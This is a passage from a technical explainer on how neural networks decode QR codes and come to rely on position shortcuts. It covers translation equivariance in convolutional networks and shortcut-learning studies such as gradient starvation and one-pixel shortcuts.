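| 1 | 60.6% | 303,000 | 92.8% |
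| 2 | 1.7% | 8,500 | 49.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 13,500 | 64.2% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 145,500 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 6,000 | 50.7% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 12,000 | 68.8% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 5,500 | 54.2% |

The average gives all eight mask patterns equal weight, and it is low because of the six rare ones, which together make up about a tenth of the training data. If the test codes had the same mix of masks as the training codes, the network would decode about 89% of them.

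A conventional decoder removes the mask and then reads every code the same way. If the transformer had learned these two steps separately, what it learned about letters from mask patterns 1 and 4 should have carried over fully to the other patterns. Some of it may have, since the network still decoded about half or more of the codes with rare masks. To find out how much carried over, the team would have had to train a network on those few thousand codes alone.

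The difficulty was in using the mask to read the letters, not in identifying the mask, which the format information records. Yoda and colleagues trained another transformer only to identify the mask, using 100,000 codes for each mask pattern, and it classified all 8,000 test codes correctly.

The team avoided this difficulty by assuming the mask was known and training a separate network for each mask. The standard has 40 versions, four levels and eight masks, so covering every combination this way would take 1,280 networks, or 160 if ordinary software removed the mask first.

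They also compared four orders for turning the grid into a list, with success rates of 90.2%, 93.3%, 93.9% and 95.5%. The best order was the one closest to the encoder's zigzag, which they think is why it did best.

This explanation is doubtful if each module enters the network separately and the numbers for each place start out random. Reordering every list in the same way then only renames the places, just as shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image makes no difference to a fully connected network. All four orders should do equally well on average, and the gap may come from chance differences between training runs. The order would matter if the software grouped neighbouring modules before passing them to the network, because the zigzag keeps each letter's bits together.

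### Past the error-correction limit

The team flipped random bits in version 3 codes and compared the transformer's success rate with the theoretical rate for the code's error correction. At level L, error correction can repair up to seven codewords, so it can always correct seven flips. It can correct more only if some of them fall in the same codeword or outside the codewords. Above nine flips, the transformer did better than both this theoretical rate and the conventional decoder pyzbar. When the damage was black squares of three by three modules, it did better than pyzbar above four errors.

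Passing the limit is less impressive than it sounds, because a reader that repairs nothing can also do so at ten flips. According to the team's formula, the theoretical success rate is about 24% with nine flips and 8% with ten. A reader that simply reads the header and text bits as they appear succeeds whenever the flips miss all of them. For the 12-character name "kawa-lab.org", these bits make up 108 of the 597 modules that the flips can hit, so this reader would succeed about 16% of the time with nine flips and about 13% with ten.

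Training on damaged codes greatly improved the transformer's results, which is better evidence of repair. The team suggests that the transformer uses the patterns of ordinary words and domain names to fill in damaged letters.

The network doesn't seem to use the error-correction bits. In version 2 codes, bit flips in the data codewords reduced its success rate, but bit flips in the error-correction codewords had little effect, even after the network was trained on damaged codes. Its success rate was also almost the same at all four correction levels, whereas pyzbar's varied substantially.

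The transformer thus ignores most of the evidence about each letter. Yoda and colleagues found that changing one character alters an average of 43.4 bits in a version 2 code at level L. Only eight bits encode the character itself, so the other altered bits must be among the 80 error-correction bits, about half of which flip. At level H, the average is 115.4 bits.

But these bits are hard to use because each one depends on many characters. On clean codes, a letter's own eight bits are enough to identify it, so training does little to make the network learn the more complicated relationship between these bits and the characters.

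### From "freedoz" to "freedom"

The team made eight new test sets of 5,000 codes each to see what else the transformer could decode. All the codes used version 3, level L and mask pattern 0. Most of the names were two words followed by an ending such as ".com" or ".org".

| Content of the name | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English words | 99.5% |
| German words | 97.1% |
| Swahili words | 96.6% |
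| English words with shuffled letters | 95.3% |
| Random letters | 94.4% |
| English words with one wrong letter | 88.1% |
| English words with digits for some letters, such as "c4t" | 72.5% |
| Two English words with no ending | 3.0% |

The high scores for Swahili and random letters show that the transformer had not just memorized a list of words. It still relied on familiar words, and did worse on slightly misspelled ones than on random letters. It turned "acrfreedoz.io" into "acrfreedom.io" and "ordbrowqer.cc" into "ordbrowser.cc", although these codes were undamaged. The codes for "z" and "m" differ in four bits, and the error-correction bits didn't match "freedom" either. Random strings are less prone to this error because they don't resemble a word that the network might produce instead. The team attributes the errors on names with digits to the training data, in which digits were much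 rarer than letters.

Systems that read text from images of pages can make the same mistake. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on pages with about 5% of the characters altered, for example by scrambling the inner letters of some words. When olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized in documents, misread a scrambled word, it produced the original word 58.63% of the time. Two traditional character-recognition programs never did this. Neither did the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Flash, which shows that a neural network can read text without this fault.

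Lee and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, more closely and found that it restored 4.9% of scrambled words but none of the words whose letters they had replaced at random. As with the QR decoder, the risk was greatest when the text was close to a real word.

Correcting one letter of a web address can make it lead to a different site. Unlike pyzbar, the transformer always produces an output. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It uses neural networks to help restore a sharp image but leaves the decoding to standard readers. It accepts a string only when several decoders agree, and it counts wrong strings separately from rejections. By that count, all the transformer's failures would be wrong strings.

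### Every letter still has its place

A network that must output the whole text can't rely on a single field. Changing any letter changes the correct output, so a network that read only the ending of each domain name would almost never succeed.

The network can still read each letter at a fixed place. A version 3 code at level L has room for 53 characters, each in its own slot. If the mask is also fixed, 53 small decoders, each taking its own eight modules as input, could together with the length count decode every clean code in the experiment. They would work equally well for Swahili and random letters, because a letter is encoded the same way in any word. The transfer to other languages therefore doesn't show that the transformer could find a letter outside these fixed slots.

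An earlier barcode decoder also split its output by position. The network in *Smart Inference for Multidigit Convolutional Neural Network based Barcode Decoding* (2020) has a separate ten-way classifier for each digit and treats the digits as independent.

Conventional QR decoders also rely on fixed places, but they first read the version, error correction level, mask and mode from the code, then work out where the letters are. The transformer never had to do this because these settings were the same in every code it was given.

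The test closest to a change of layout used names without endings, and the transformer's success rate was 3.0%. In most cases, it added an ending that wasn't there. The word "pianofox" occupies the same slots with or without ".com" after it, so only the length count, the error-correction bits and the contents of the later slots differ. The result shows that the transformer relied on the usual form of a domain name even when the length count contradicted it, but it doesn't show what would happen if the letters were moved.

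A test with a shifted layout would be easy to make. QR codes can include an optional 12-bit header that declares the character set. Adding it moves every letter 12 bits along the path, but a standard reader that supports the header still returns the same text. Putting "https://" in front of each name would also move the letters, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the network was not trained on text in that form.

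The transformer may fail such a test because it uses learned absolute positions. Each place has its own set of numbers, which training adjusts independently of the others. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) studied this design in a small transformer that had to copy the symbol a fixed number of steps before the end of a sequence. After training on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols, its accuracy was 100% within that range but about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing would score 5%. On the longer sequences, the network kept attending to a place within the training range, and training had never adjusted the numbers for the places beyond it.

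Singh and colleagues also trained a version with rotary positions, which affect attention only through the distance between two places. It still scored 83% on sequences of 48 symbols. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found a similar contrast in text classifiers. Moving the same text to different positions with padding affected a model with learned absolute positions but not the two tested models with rotary positions.

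Unlike the copying network, the QR decoder always receives input of the same length for a given version, so training adjusts the numbers for every place, including those that usually hold padding. Because names vary in length, endings such as ".com" also appear in many different slots. The 12-bit header would change which letter of the name each place holds, but it would therefore not move the letters into places the network had not been trained on. Yoda and colleagues leave the comparison of position schemes to future work.

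## How can a convolutional network tell where in the image a cue lies?

Real convolutional networks can get some information about a pattern's location from the way they handle the edges of the image, from the steps that shrink it and from the layers that produce the label. Without these effects, a network that averages its filters' responses over the whole image, as the health-pass experiment's ResNet18 does, should give the same answer wherever the pattern lies.

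### Equivariance and invariance

Let x be an image, S a shift and f an operation that a network performs. Under the usual definitions, also used in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025), f is equivariant if f(Sx) = S f(x), so that shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount, and invariant if f(Sx) = f(x), so that shifting the image leaves the output unchanged. A convolution should be equivariant, so the average or maximum of its responses over all places should be invariant.

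In an example row of eight pixels, two neighbours are 1 and the rest are 0. A filter adds each pixel to the pixels on either side of it.

| Place of the pair | Responses | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Pixels 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.625 |

Moving the pair from pixels 2 and 3 to pixels 5 and 6 shifts the responses three places without changing their maximum or average. The average does change when the pair touches the left edge. Pixel 1 has no left neighbour, so the network uses a zero in its place, which is called zero padding. Away from the edges, the pair produces four non-zero responses, but here one of them falls outside the row and the average drops to 0.625. A later unit could use this drop to detect that the pair touches the edge.

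### Lost responses at the edge

Some filters lose their entire response to a cue at one edge of the image. Suppose a filter copies each pixel's left neighbour in a row of eight pixels. If only pixel 1 is black, with a value of 1, the response appears at place 2 and the maximum over the row is 1. If only pixel 8 is black, the response would fall at place 9, which doesn't exist, so the maximum is 0. The maximum therefore differs between the two ends of the row, even though the cue is a single black pixel in both cases.

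Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a convolutional network can learn to tell where in an image a cue lies. They put the same image patch at the top left or bottom right of a picture and trained a network to classify the patch's location. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 filter, used zero padding and took the maximum response over the whole image. It classified the location perfectly.

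A single small filter is affected only within a few pixels of the edge, but stacked layers carry the effect inwards. Suppose all six pixels in a row are 1, and three layers apply the adding filter one after another:

- The first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2.
- The second gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5.
- The third gives 13, 22, 26, 26, 22, 13.

The pixels were all the same, but each response now indicates the distance to the nearest edge. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in networks that generate images. Position information starts at the edges, spreads through the stacked layers and weakens towards the centre.

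To measure how far from the image edge the effect reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank photographs to 56×56 pixels, placed each in one of two opposite corners of a black square, and added a black border of up to 512 pixels on every side. A ResNet-18 trained to tell the two corners apart could still do so with a 128-pixel border. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can cover the whole image. A network whose units each depended on at most 33×33 pixels could not tell the corners apart when the photographs were far from the edge.

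### Does other padding hide the location?

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether a network would use location when the task didn't require it. Each image showed a red and a green block side by side on black, and the label depended on which was on the left. In the training images, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it. The network had four convolutional layers and took the maximum response over the image.

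In a different test, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021, *Position, Padding and Predictions*) trained small networks to classify photographs, then froze the weights and trained an extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the network's last responses. A correlation of 1 between predicted and true positions would mean the predictions put the pixels in exactly the right order.

| Treatment of the edge | Red and green blocks, usual heights | Red and green blocks, swapped heights | Correlation with horizontal position |
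|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% | 0.204 |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% | 0.406 |
| Circular padding, with values from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% | 0.296 |
| Full padding, with enough zeros for every weight to pass over every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% | Not tested |
| Reflected pixels | Not tested | Not tested | 0.212 |
| Repeated edge pixels | Not tested | Not tested | 0.218 |

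Networks without padding depended entirely on location in one experiment and revealed the least about it in the other because the two experiments measure different things. Without padding, a filter responds only where its whole window fits inside the image. If it detects a block at the bottom of its window, it can never respond to a block near the top edge, because the window would stick out. This still lets the network separate top from bottom, but predicting the position of every pixel in a photograph is harder when no zeros mark the edge.

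Circular padding makes a convolution exactly equivariant if the image wraps around when it shifts. It still gave a higher correlation than padding with reflected or repeated pixels. Islam and colleagues suggest this is because opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, so wrapping creates a visible seam. Circular padding also hurts accuracy on the blocks, where wrapping adds content that wasn't in the image.

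Full padding worked well on the blocks partly because their background was black. Black pixels are zeros, so the padding extended the background. On photographs, a one-layer readout applied directly to the image located pixels better with two rings of zeros (correlation 0.397) than with one (0.274).

More recent evidence for the role of the edges comes from *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026). Its drone planner lost little performance when the developers removed an explicit source of position information, and they credit zero padding with replacing it.

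Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, report that a network that can work out exact locations doesn't always use them. They compared image generators with two mathematical models, one that had exact locations and one whose only location information came from any edge of the image within its window. The edge-only model better matched the networks trained on digits, clothing and small photographs. For faces, the exact-location model better matched a network whose units could depend on the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that this is because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the face dataset, as fields do in a fixed layout.

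### Location that survives averaging

Averaging a filter's responses discards their positions, but the network keeps a separate average for each filter. Suppose filter A copies each pixel's left neighbour and filter B copies its right neighbour. In a row of eight, a black pixel at the left edge gives an average of 1/8 for A and 0 for B. At the right edge, the averages are 0 and 1/8, and anywhere else they are both 1/8. Together, the two averages show whether the pixel is at the left edge, at the right edge or somewhere in between.

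In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell, using only one average per possible answer. It scored 100% on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 cells, whether the padding consisted of zeros, reflected pixels or repeated pixels. In a second network, they shuffled the averages before the final layer, and accuracy with zero padding was 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% respectively. In the example above, swapping A and B at random would make the two edges indistinguishable.

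The team concludes that recognizing location depends on the order of the averages, while recognizing the object mostly doesn't. The contrast is less clear than results on the larger grids suggest. On the 3×3 grid, shuffling the averages lowered accuracy by 21 points for location, with nine possible cells, and by nine points for object identity, with ten possible kinds. On the 7×7 grid, there were 49 possible cells but still only ten kinds of object, so the larger number of options also made the location task harder.

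The team also found location-sensitive filters in a network trained to label every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2,048 filters by how much each filter's average output changed when the image was mirrored. Switching off the top 500 lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random filters lowered it to 70.5%.

Location may matter less for recognizing ordinary objects. In every setup in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a network's responses recognized the class better when those responses were averaged over the image than when they were not.

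### Shrinking and flattening

Most convolutional networks shrink their maps of responses, either by moving a filter two pixels at a time or by keeping only the largest response in each small window. For example, if the responses are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, keeping the larger of each pair gives 1, 1, 0, with an average of 2/3. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the pairs become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the average drops to 1/3. If it moves one place further, the average returns to 2/3.

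*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) reports this cycle on handwritten digits, with accuracy peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size. By itself, this effect shows only where a pattern lies relative to a repeating grid. Each further halving doubles the grid's spacing, so after the five halvings in a standard ResNet18, the grid repeats every 32 pixels.

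XCiT is a transformer that also contains convolutions. Michaeli and Soudry replaced the parts of it that break equivariance, including the shrinking steps and zero padding. They shifted images by random whole numbers of pixels, wrapping them around at the edges. The smaller version of the redesigned network gave the same label before and after the shift for 99.2% of images, up from 83.7%, with almost no change in accuracy. They changed several parts at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking.

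Flattening preserves location more directly. The network lists all the responses instead of averaging them, and a fully connected layer gives each one its own weight. In the row of eight pixels, suppose the weights are +1 for the left half and −1 for the right half. The pair at pixels 2 and 3 then scores 6, and the same pair at pixels 5 and 6 scores −4. The convolution was equivariant in both cases, which let the next layer detect the location.

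VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ends in fully connected layers. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced them with averaging and a single output layer. Shifting photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction lowered the original network's accuracy by an average of nine percentage points, and the redesigned network's by six. A version that took averages at several depths lost five. The redesign is therefore not fully invariant to shifts, although the team describes it as invariant "by construction". They attribute the remaining loss to the shrinking steps. VGG-16's zero padding may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

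### Fully connected networks and transformers

A network that is fully connected from the first layer has no equivariance, since each pixel has its own weights. A vision transformer without position encodings, the numbers that mark each patch's place, is closer to the opposite extreme. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that reordering the inputs to such a transformer reorders its outputs in the same way and doesn't otherwise change them. If the network then averages the outputs, shuffling the patches of an image can't affect the label. Location within a patch still matters because the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel in it, so the network can distinguish a letter of a QR code from the same letter moved by half a patch, but not from one moved by exactly one patch.

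Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, trained vision transformers with and without position encodings. The networks did better without the encodings on satellite images, where a river or road can appear anywhere. They did much worse without them on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit. Location is part of that task because the neighbouring digits are also legible.

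Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, measured whether neighbouring patches had similar internal representations in vision transformers. In networks without positional encodings, they were similar on normal images, but the pattern collapsed when Mannes shuffled the patches. The similarity had come from the content, since neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to look alike. In networks with encodings, much of the pattern remained after shuffling, whether the encodings were learned, fixed or rotary. The rotary result doesn't show that the network had worked out absolute positions, because the measure compares pairs of patches and the distance between them could be enough to produce the pattern.

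### A ResNet18 and a 29-pixel code

The following is an inference from ResNet18's design, not a finding of the health-pass experiment. Leygonie and colleagues generated their QR codes with one pixel per module, so a version 3 code without a white border is 29 pixels wide. If they used a standard ResNet18 and didn't enlarge the images, the network would halve the width five times, rounding up, to 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

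The averaging step would then have only one place to average over, so it would discard nothing. The last halving would act like flattening, with separate weights for each of the four places in the 2×2 map. The downsampling grid also repeats only every 32 pixels, so no two modules in the code would have the same alignment with it. With a white border of four modules, the image would be 37 pixels wide and the final map would have four places, still few to average over.

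Enlarging the code to 224×224 pixels would give a final map of 7×7 positions. But each response in that map can depend on a window of 435×435 pixels, which is large enough to reach the image's edges from any position.

A QR code also contains its own landmarks, three finder patterns that stay in the corners when a longer name pushes the class word along the zigzag. Even in a perfectly equivariant network, a filter with a large enough window could respond to a module at a fixed distance from one of these patterns. Equivariance guarantees only that the responses move with the whole code, not that they follow a word that moves within it. Neither circular padding nor averaging would therefore prevent a network from learning to read the class word at a fixed place.

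## Why does training settle on position when the content is also there?

A network can detect location without relying on it. In the stars-and-moons images, shape and location were each enough to predict the label, but the fully connected network learned only location. During training, a network first learns to use the cues that reduce the error fastest. Once the error is small, training changes the network very little, so it learns little about other cues.

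### Two cues and a shrinking error

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows the effect. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the products to get a score, which should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and two cues always have the same sign as the label. The content cue is +1 or −1, and the position cue is +3 or −3, perhaps because it covers more pixels.

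The margin m is the score times the label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) per example. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent adds 1/(1 + eᵐ) to the content weight and three times as much to the position weight. The fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ), the error signal, is 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the classifier becomes confidently right.

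If both weights start at zero, the first step raises the position weight to 1.5 and the content weight to 0.5. The margin is then 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, and the error signal falls to 0.007. The table compares this with training on the content cue alone.

| Steps | Content weight, both cues | Error signal, both cues | Content weight, content alone | Error signal, content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
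| 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.0009 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

The position cue is three times as large and has three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. After 100 steps, if the cue points to the wrong class, the margin is about 0.7 − 6.3 = −5.6, and the classifier is confidently wrong. If the cue is missing, the classifier is still right, but only by a margin of 0.7, which the other pixels in a real image could easily outweigh.

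*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

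### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the example above, both cues predicted the label perfectly, but the position cue was more available because it was larger.

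The team trained networks on artificial data with two cues. The main cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rival cue was no more reliable but more available. They compared each network's reliance on the rival cue with that of the statistically best classifier. Networks with non-linear units relied on the rival cue more than that classifier did. If the rival cue was available enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks were more biased towards it.

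ResNet18 behaved the same way on pictures of a circle and a square, where the two cues were the shapes' colours. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict the logistic example. This is probably because both cues in the artificial data were sometimes wrong, so the classes overlapped and there was one best way to weigh the cues. A linear model can reach that weighting whatever the cues' sizes by giving a larger cue a smaller weight. When a cue is always right, the loss can keep shrinking without reaching a minimum, and the cues' sizes still affect how the model weighs them.

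A linear model can even favour a large, unreliable cue over a perfect one. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the label. Another matched the label in only 90% of the examples but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

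The model used the large input for the roughly 900 examples where that input worked and memorized the other 100 or so by their noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model will depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if there are few exceptions, many noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a sufficient margin, and a large cue needs only a small weight.

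On a health pass, the modules that encode the holder's name and date of birth could serve as the noise. If a few training passes had the class word in an unusual place, a network could memorize those passes by the holder's name and still read one fixed place on all the others.

All modules in a QR code are the same size, so how available a cue is depends more on how much computation it requires. Because of the mask, a classifier has to compare a module with the format bits to read one bit of the class word, which is an exclusive-or rule. It could detect a difference in grid size between the classes without this comparison.

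*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a case of this kind, where the true rule is an exclusive-or but a simpler cue also correlates with the label. It proves that the simpler cue dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

Availability and predictivity are partly linked in practice. In experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut was easier to learn the more often it agreed with the true label. A fixed layout makes position as predictive as possible, because the class word is in the same place on every pass.

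### A white patch for each class

Several teams have added a cue to ordinary pictures at a position that depends on the picture's class. Suhail and Sethi added their 4×4-pixel white patch, which indicates the class only by its position, to four image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, and CIFAR-10's small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

All the networks scored almost perfectly on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks the least.

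Suhail and Sethi wrote a shorter version with Vrinda Goel for the AAAI 2026 conference. It adds transformers without position encodings but contradicts itself about them. According to the abstract, these transformers were especially prone to ignoring the image in favour of the shortcut, but according to the results and conclusion, transformers with position encodings relied on it most, while those without them performed much more like convolutional networks. The full paper doesn't compare the two kinds, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

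The version in the results is more plausible for the white patch, because a transformer without position encodings can't determine which of its input patches contains the white square. The abstract may partly reflect another experiment in the shorter paper, where the cue was a region's brightness.

Both versions report that higher learning rates (larger training steps) increased reliance on the patch. The logistic example doesn't explain this, because its two weights keep the same ratio at any step size. Suhail and Sethi suggest that fast training favours patterns that are easy to learn. Low rates may also only delay the shortcut, since longer training made the networks rely on it more.

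### One pixel is enough

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, wanted to make published photographs useless to anyone who trained a network on them without permission. For each class in CIFAR-10, they searched for the pixel position and colour that would alter the images most strongly and consistently, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. Networks trained on these images quickly reached almost 100% accuracy on them, but did poorly on unaltered test images, where guessing would score 10%.

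| Network | Type | Test accuracy after ordinary training | Test accuracy after training with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Convolutional | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| CVT-7-4 | Compact transformer | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | Compact transformer | 88.98% | 17.95% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Convolutional | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 94.10% | 11.45% |

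Here the two transformers did slightly better than most of the convolutional networks, so the ranking in the white-patch experiment does not hold in general. Size made no clear difference either. Convolutional networks with 0.37 million to 146 million weights scored between 14.7% and 21.8%.

The team shuffled the planted pixels among the photographs to check what ResNet-18 had learned. The network predicted the label associated with the pixel 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on unaltered images.

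Before training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights also moved less from their random starting values than they did with unaltered photographs. This fits the idea that gradient descent finds the pixel rule first because it is closer to those values.

The pixel's colour, as well as its position, could help identify the class. Wu and colleagues chose among eight extreme colours for ten classes, so a rule based on colour alone could classify at most 80% of the images. The networks must have used something else as well, probably location. They learned the cue even though the standard training procedure cropped and mirrored the images at random, which varied the pixel's exact place.

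In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) had already found the same weakness in larger images. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224×224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's location and colour varied slightly around an average set for each class. Two large convolutional networks scored almost perfectly when the test images had the right pixel. Their accuracy was at or below chance when the images had another class's pixel, and near chance when they had no planted pixel.

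The team also tried adding the pixel to only three of the ten classes. The network learned the other seven from the photographs themselves, with almost 90% accuracy, but still didn't use the content of the three marked classes. Without the pixel, its accuracy on those three was below chance. The absence of a pixel had probably become a cue too, since every training image without one belonged to the other seven classes.

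In another experiment, the network first learned to classify unaltered photographs with almost 90% accuracy, then the team continued training with the pixel added. Accuracy fell to 0% on images with another class's pixel and to near chance on images without one. Gradient starvation alone does not explain this drop, because it slows the learning of content without erasing what the network already knows. But different cues share weights in a deep network, so strengthening the response to one can damage the response to another.

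Shortcut learning affects multiple layers of a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the earlier layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, while the later ones contributed most to losing the intended cue.

### When the cue is sometimes wrong

In most of these experiments, the planted cue appeared in every training image and always indicated the correct class. If the cue is missing or wrong in some images, the network can reduce its training error by learning the content. Malhotra and colleagues tested this by leaving the planted pixel out of some training images. When 90% of the images had it, accuracy on images without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training. That accuracy rose as fewer training images had the pixel, but it had not fully recovered when 70% had it.

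A network can also come to rely on content later in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that a network trained on digits whose colour was a clue to the label learned the colour quickly, and that the digit became the dominant cue only later.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether a cue's reliability early in training affects later behaviour. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the photograph's class. They then tested two convolutional networks on photographs with another class's texture.

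| Texture matched the class in early training | Accuracy after early training | After one more epoch with a shortcut-rich texture | After 48 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One pass through training data with a highly predictive texture removed most of the benefit of a good start. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images early in training didn't help either if the texture still gave the label.

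The cue in this study was texture, so the numbers do not directly apply to position. But the result suggests a risk for a health-pass classifier that trains first on many layouts and then on passes from a single issuer. The second stage could undo the first, as it did when Malhotra and colleagues added the pixel later.

### Can an unbalanced cue help?

In one study, a strong but imperfect positional cue made success more likely. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the first number was odd or even. They varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the transformers on 2,048 sequences where it was always wrong. They ran each setting 30 times from different random starting weights and counted a run as successful if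 it scored 100% on this test at any check during training.

| How often the first number gave the right answer | Two layers, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% of runs succeeded | 0% of runs succeeded |
| 70% | 53% | 67% |
| 90% | 67% | 77% |

When the network had one layer and the shortcut worked 90% of the time, only 3 to 7% of runs succeeded. The larger networks typically learned the shortcut first and dropped it later.

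Chou and Hoang propose an explanation they call shortcut saturation. Once the network answers the easy examples confidently, those examples produce almost no error signal, and most of the gradient comes from the exceptions. In a related task, where the shortcut used the largest number, the exceptions' gradient was about nine times as strong as that of the easy examples in one-layer models and about 17 times as strong in two-layer models with two heads.

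The ratio of nine does not by itself explain how a network escapes the shortcut. Suppose a network relies entirely on a shortcut that works 90% of the time. It does best by answering with 90% confidence, which leaves an error signal of 0.1 on each easy example and 0.9 on each exception. But there are nine times as many easy examples, so the two groups' total signals cancel and the network stays as it is. The two-layer models must also have been able to learn something that reduced the error on the exceptions without getting the easy examples wrong. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

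The shortcut in this task was also part of the true rule, since the first number is one of the five in the sum. Learning to read it may have been a useful first step. When the first number alone did not help predict the answer, none of the two-layer runs succeeded, even though there was no shortcut to learn instead. A white patch in a photograph does not help in this way, because it contains no part of the object.

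Some successes were also temporary. In the task with the largest number, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) let 21 of 30 runs reach 100%, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

### A class word that never moves

The white patch example shows that a network can neglect the content when location alone gives the label, and the one-pixel experiments show much the same for a mixture of location and colour. Fixed-place reading is different because the network does use the content. In a fully connected network, it can arise without competition between cues.

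If the class word always comes first, the modules further along hold parts of names and dates. A module's weight changes in proportion to its value and the error signal. The values of these later modules are unrelated to the label, so the changes tend to cancel out, however large the error is. No training example requires the network to read the class word there, so it never learns to.

A convolutional network is better suited to recognizing the word in a new position because its filters apply the same weights everywhere. But the zigzag can change the word's shape when it moves, and the later layers may have learned to use the filters' responses only at the word's usual position.

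Chou and Hoang's task is the closest of these experiments to fixed-place reading, because the network had to read a value at a known place. However, up to half of the task's training examples were exceptions, whereas a fixed layout has none. Without exceptions, the error signal still shrinks as the network learns the fixed-place rule, but no examples remain to push it towards a different rule.

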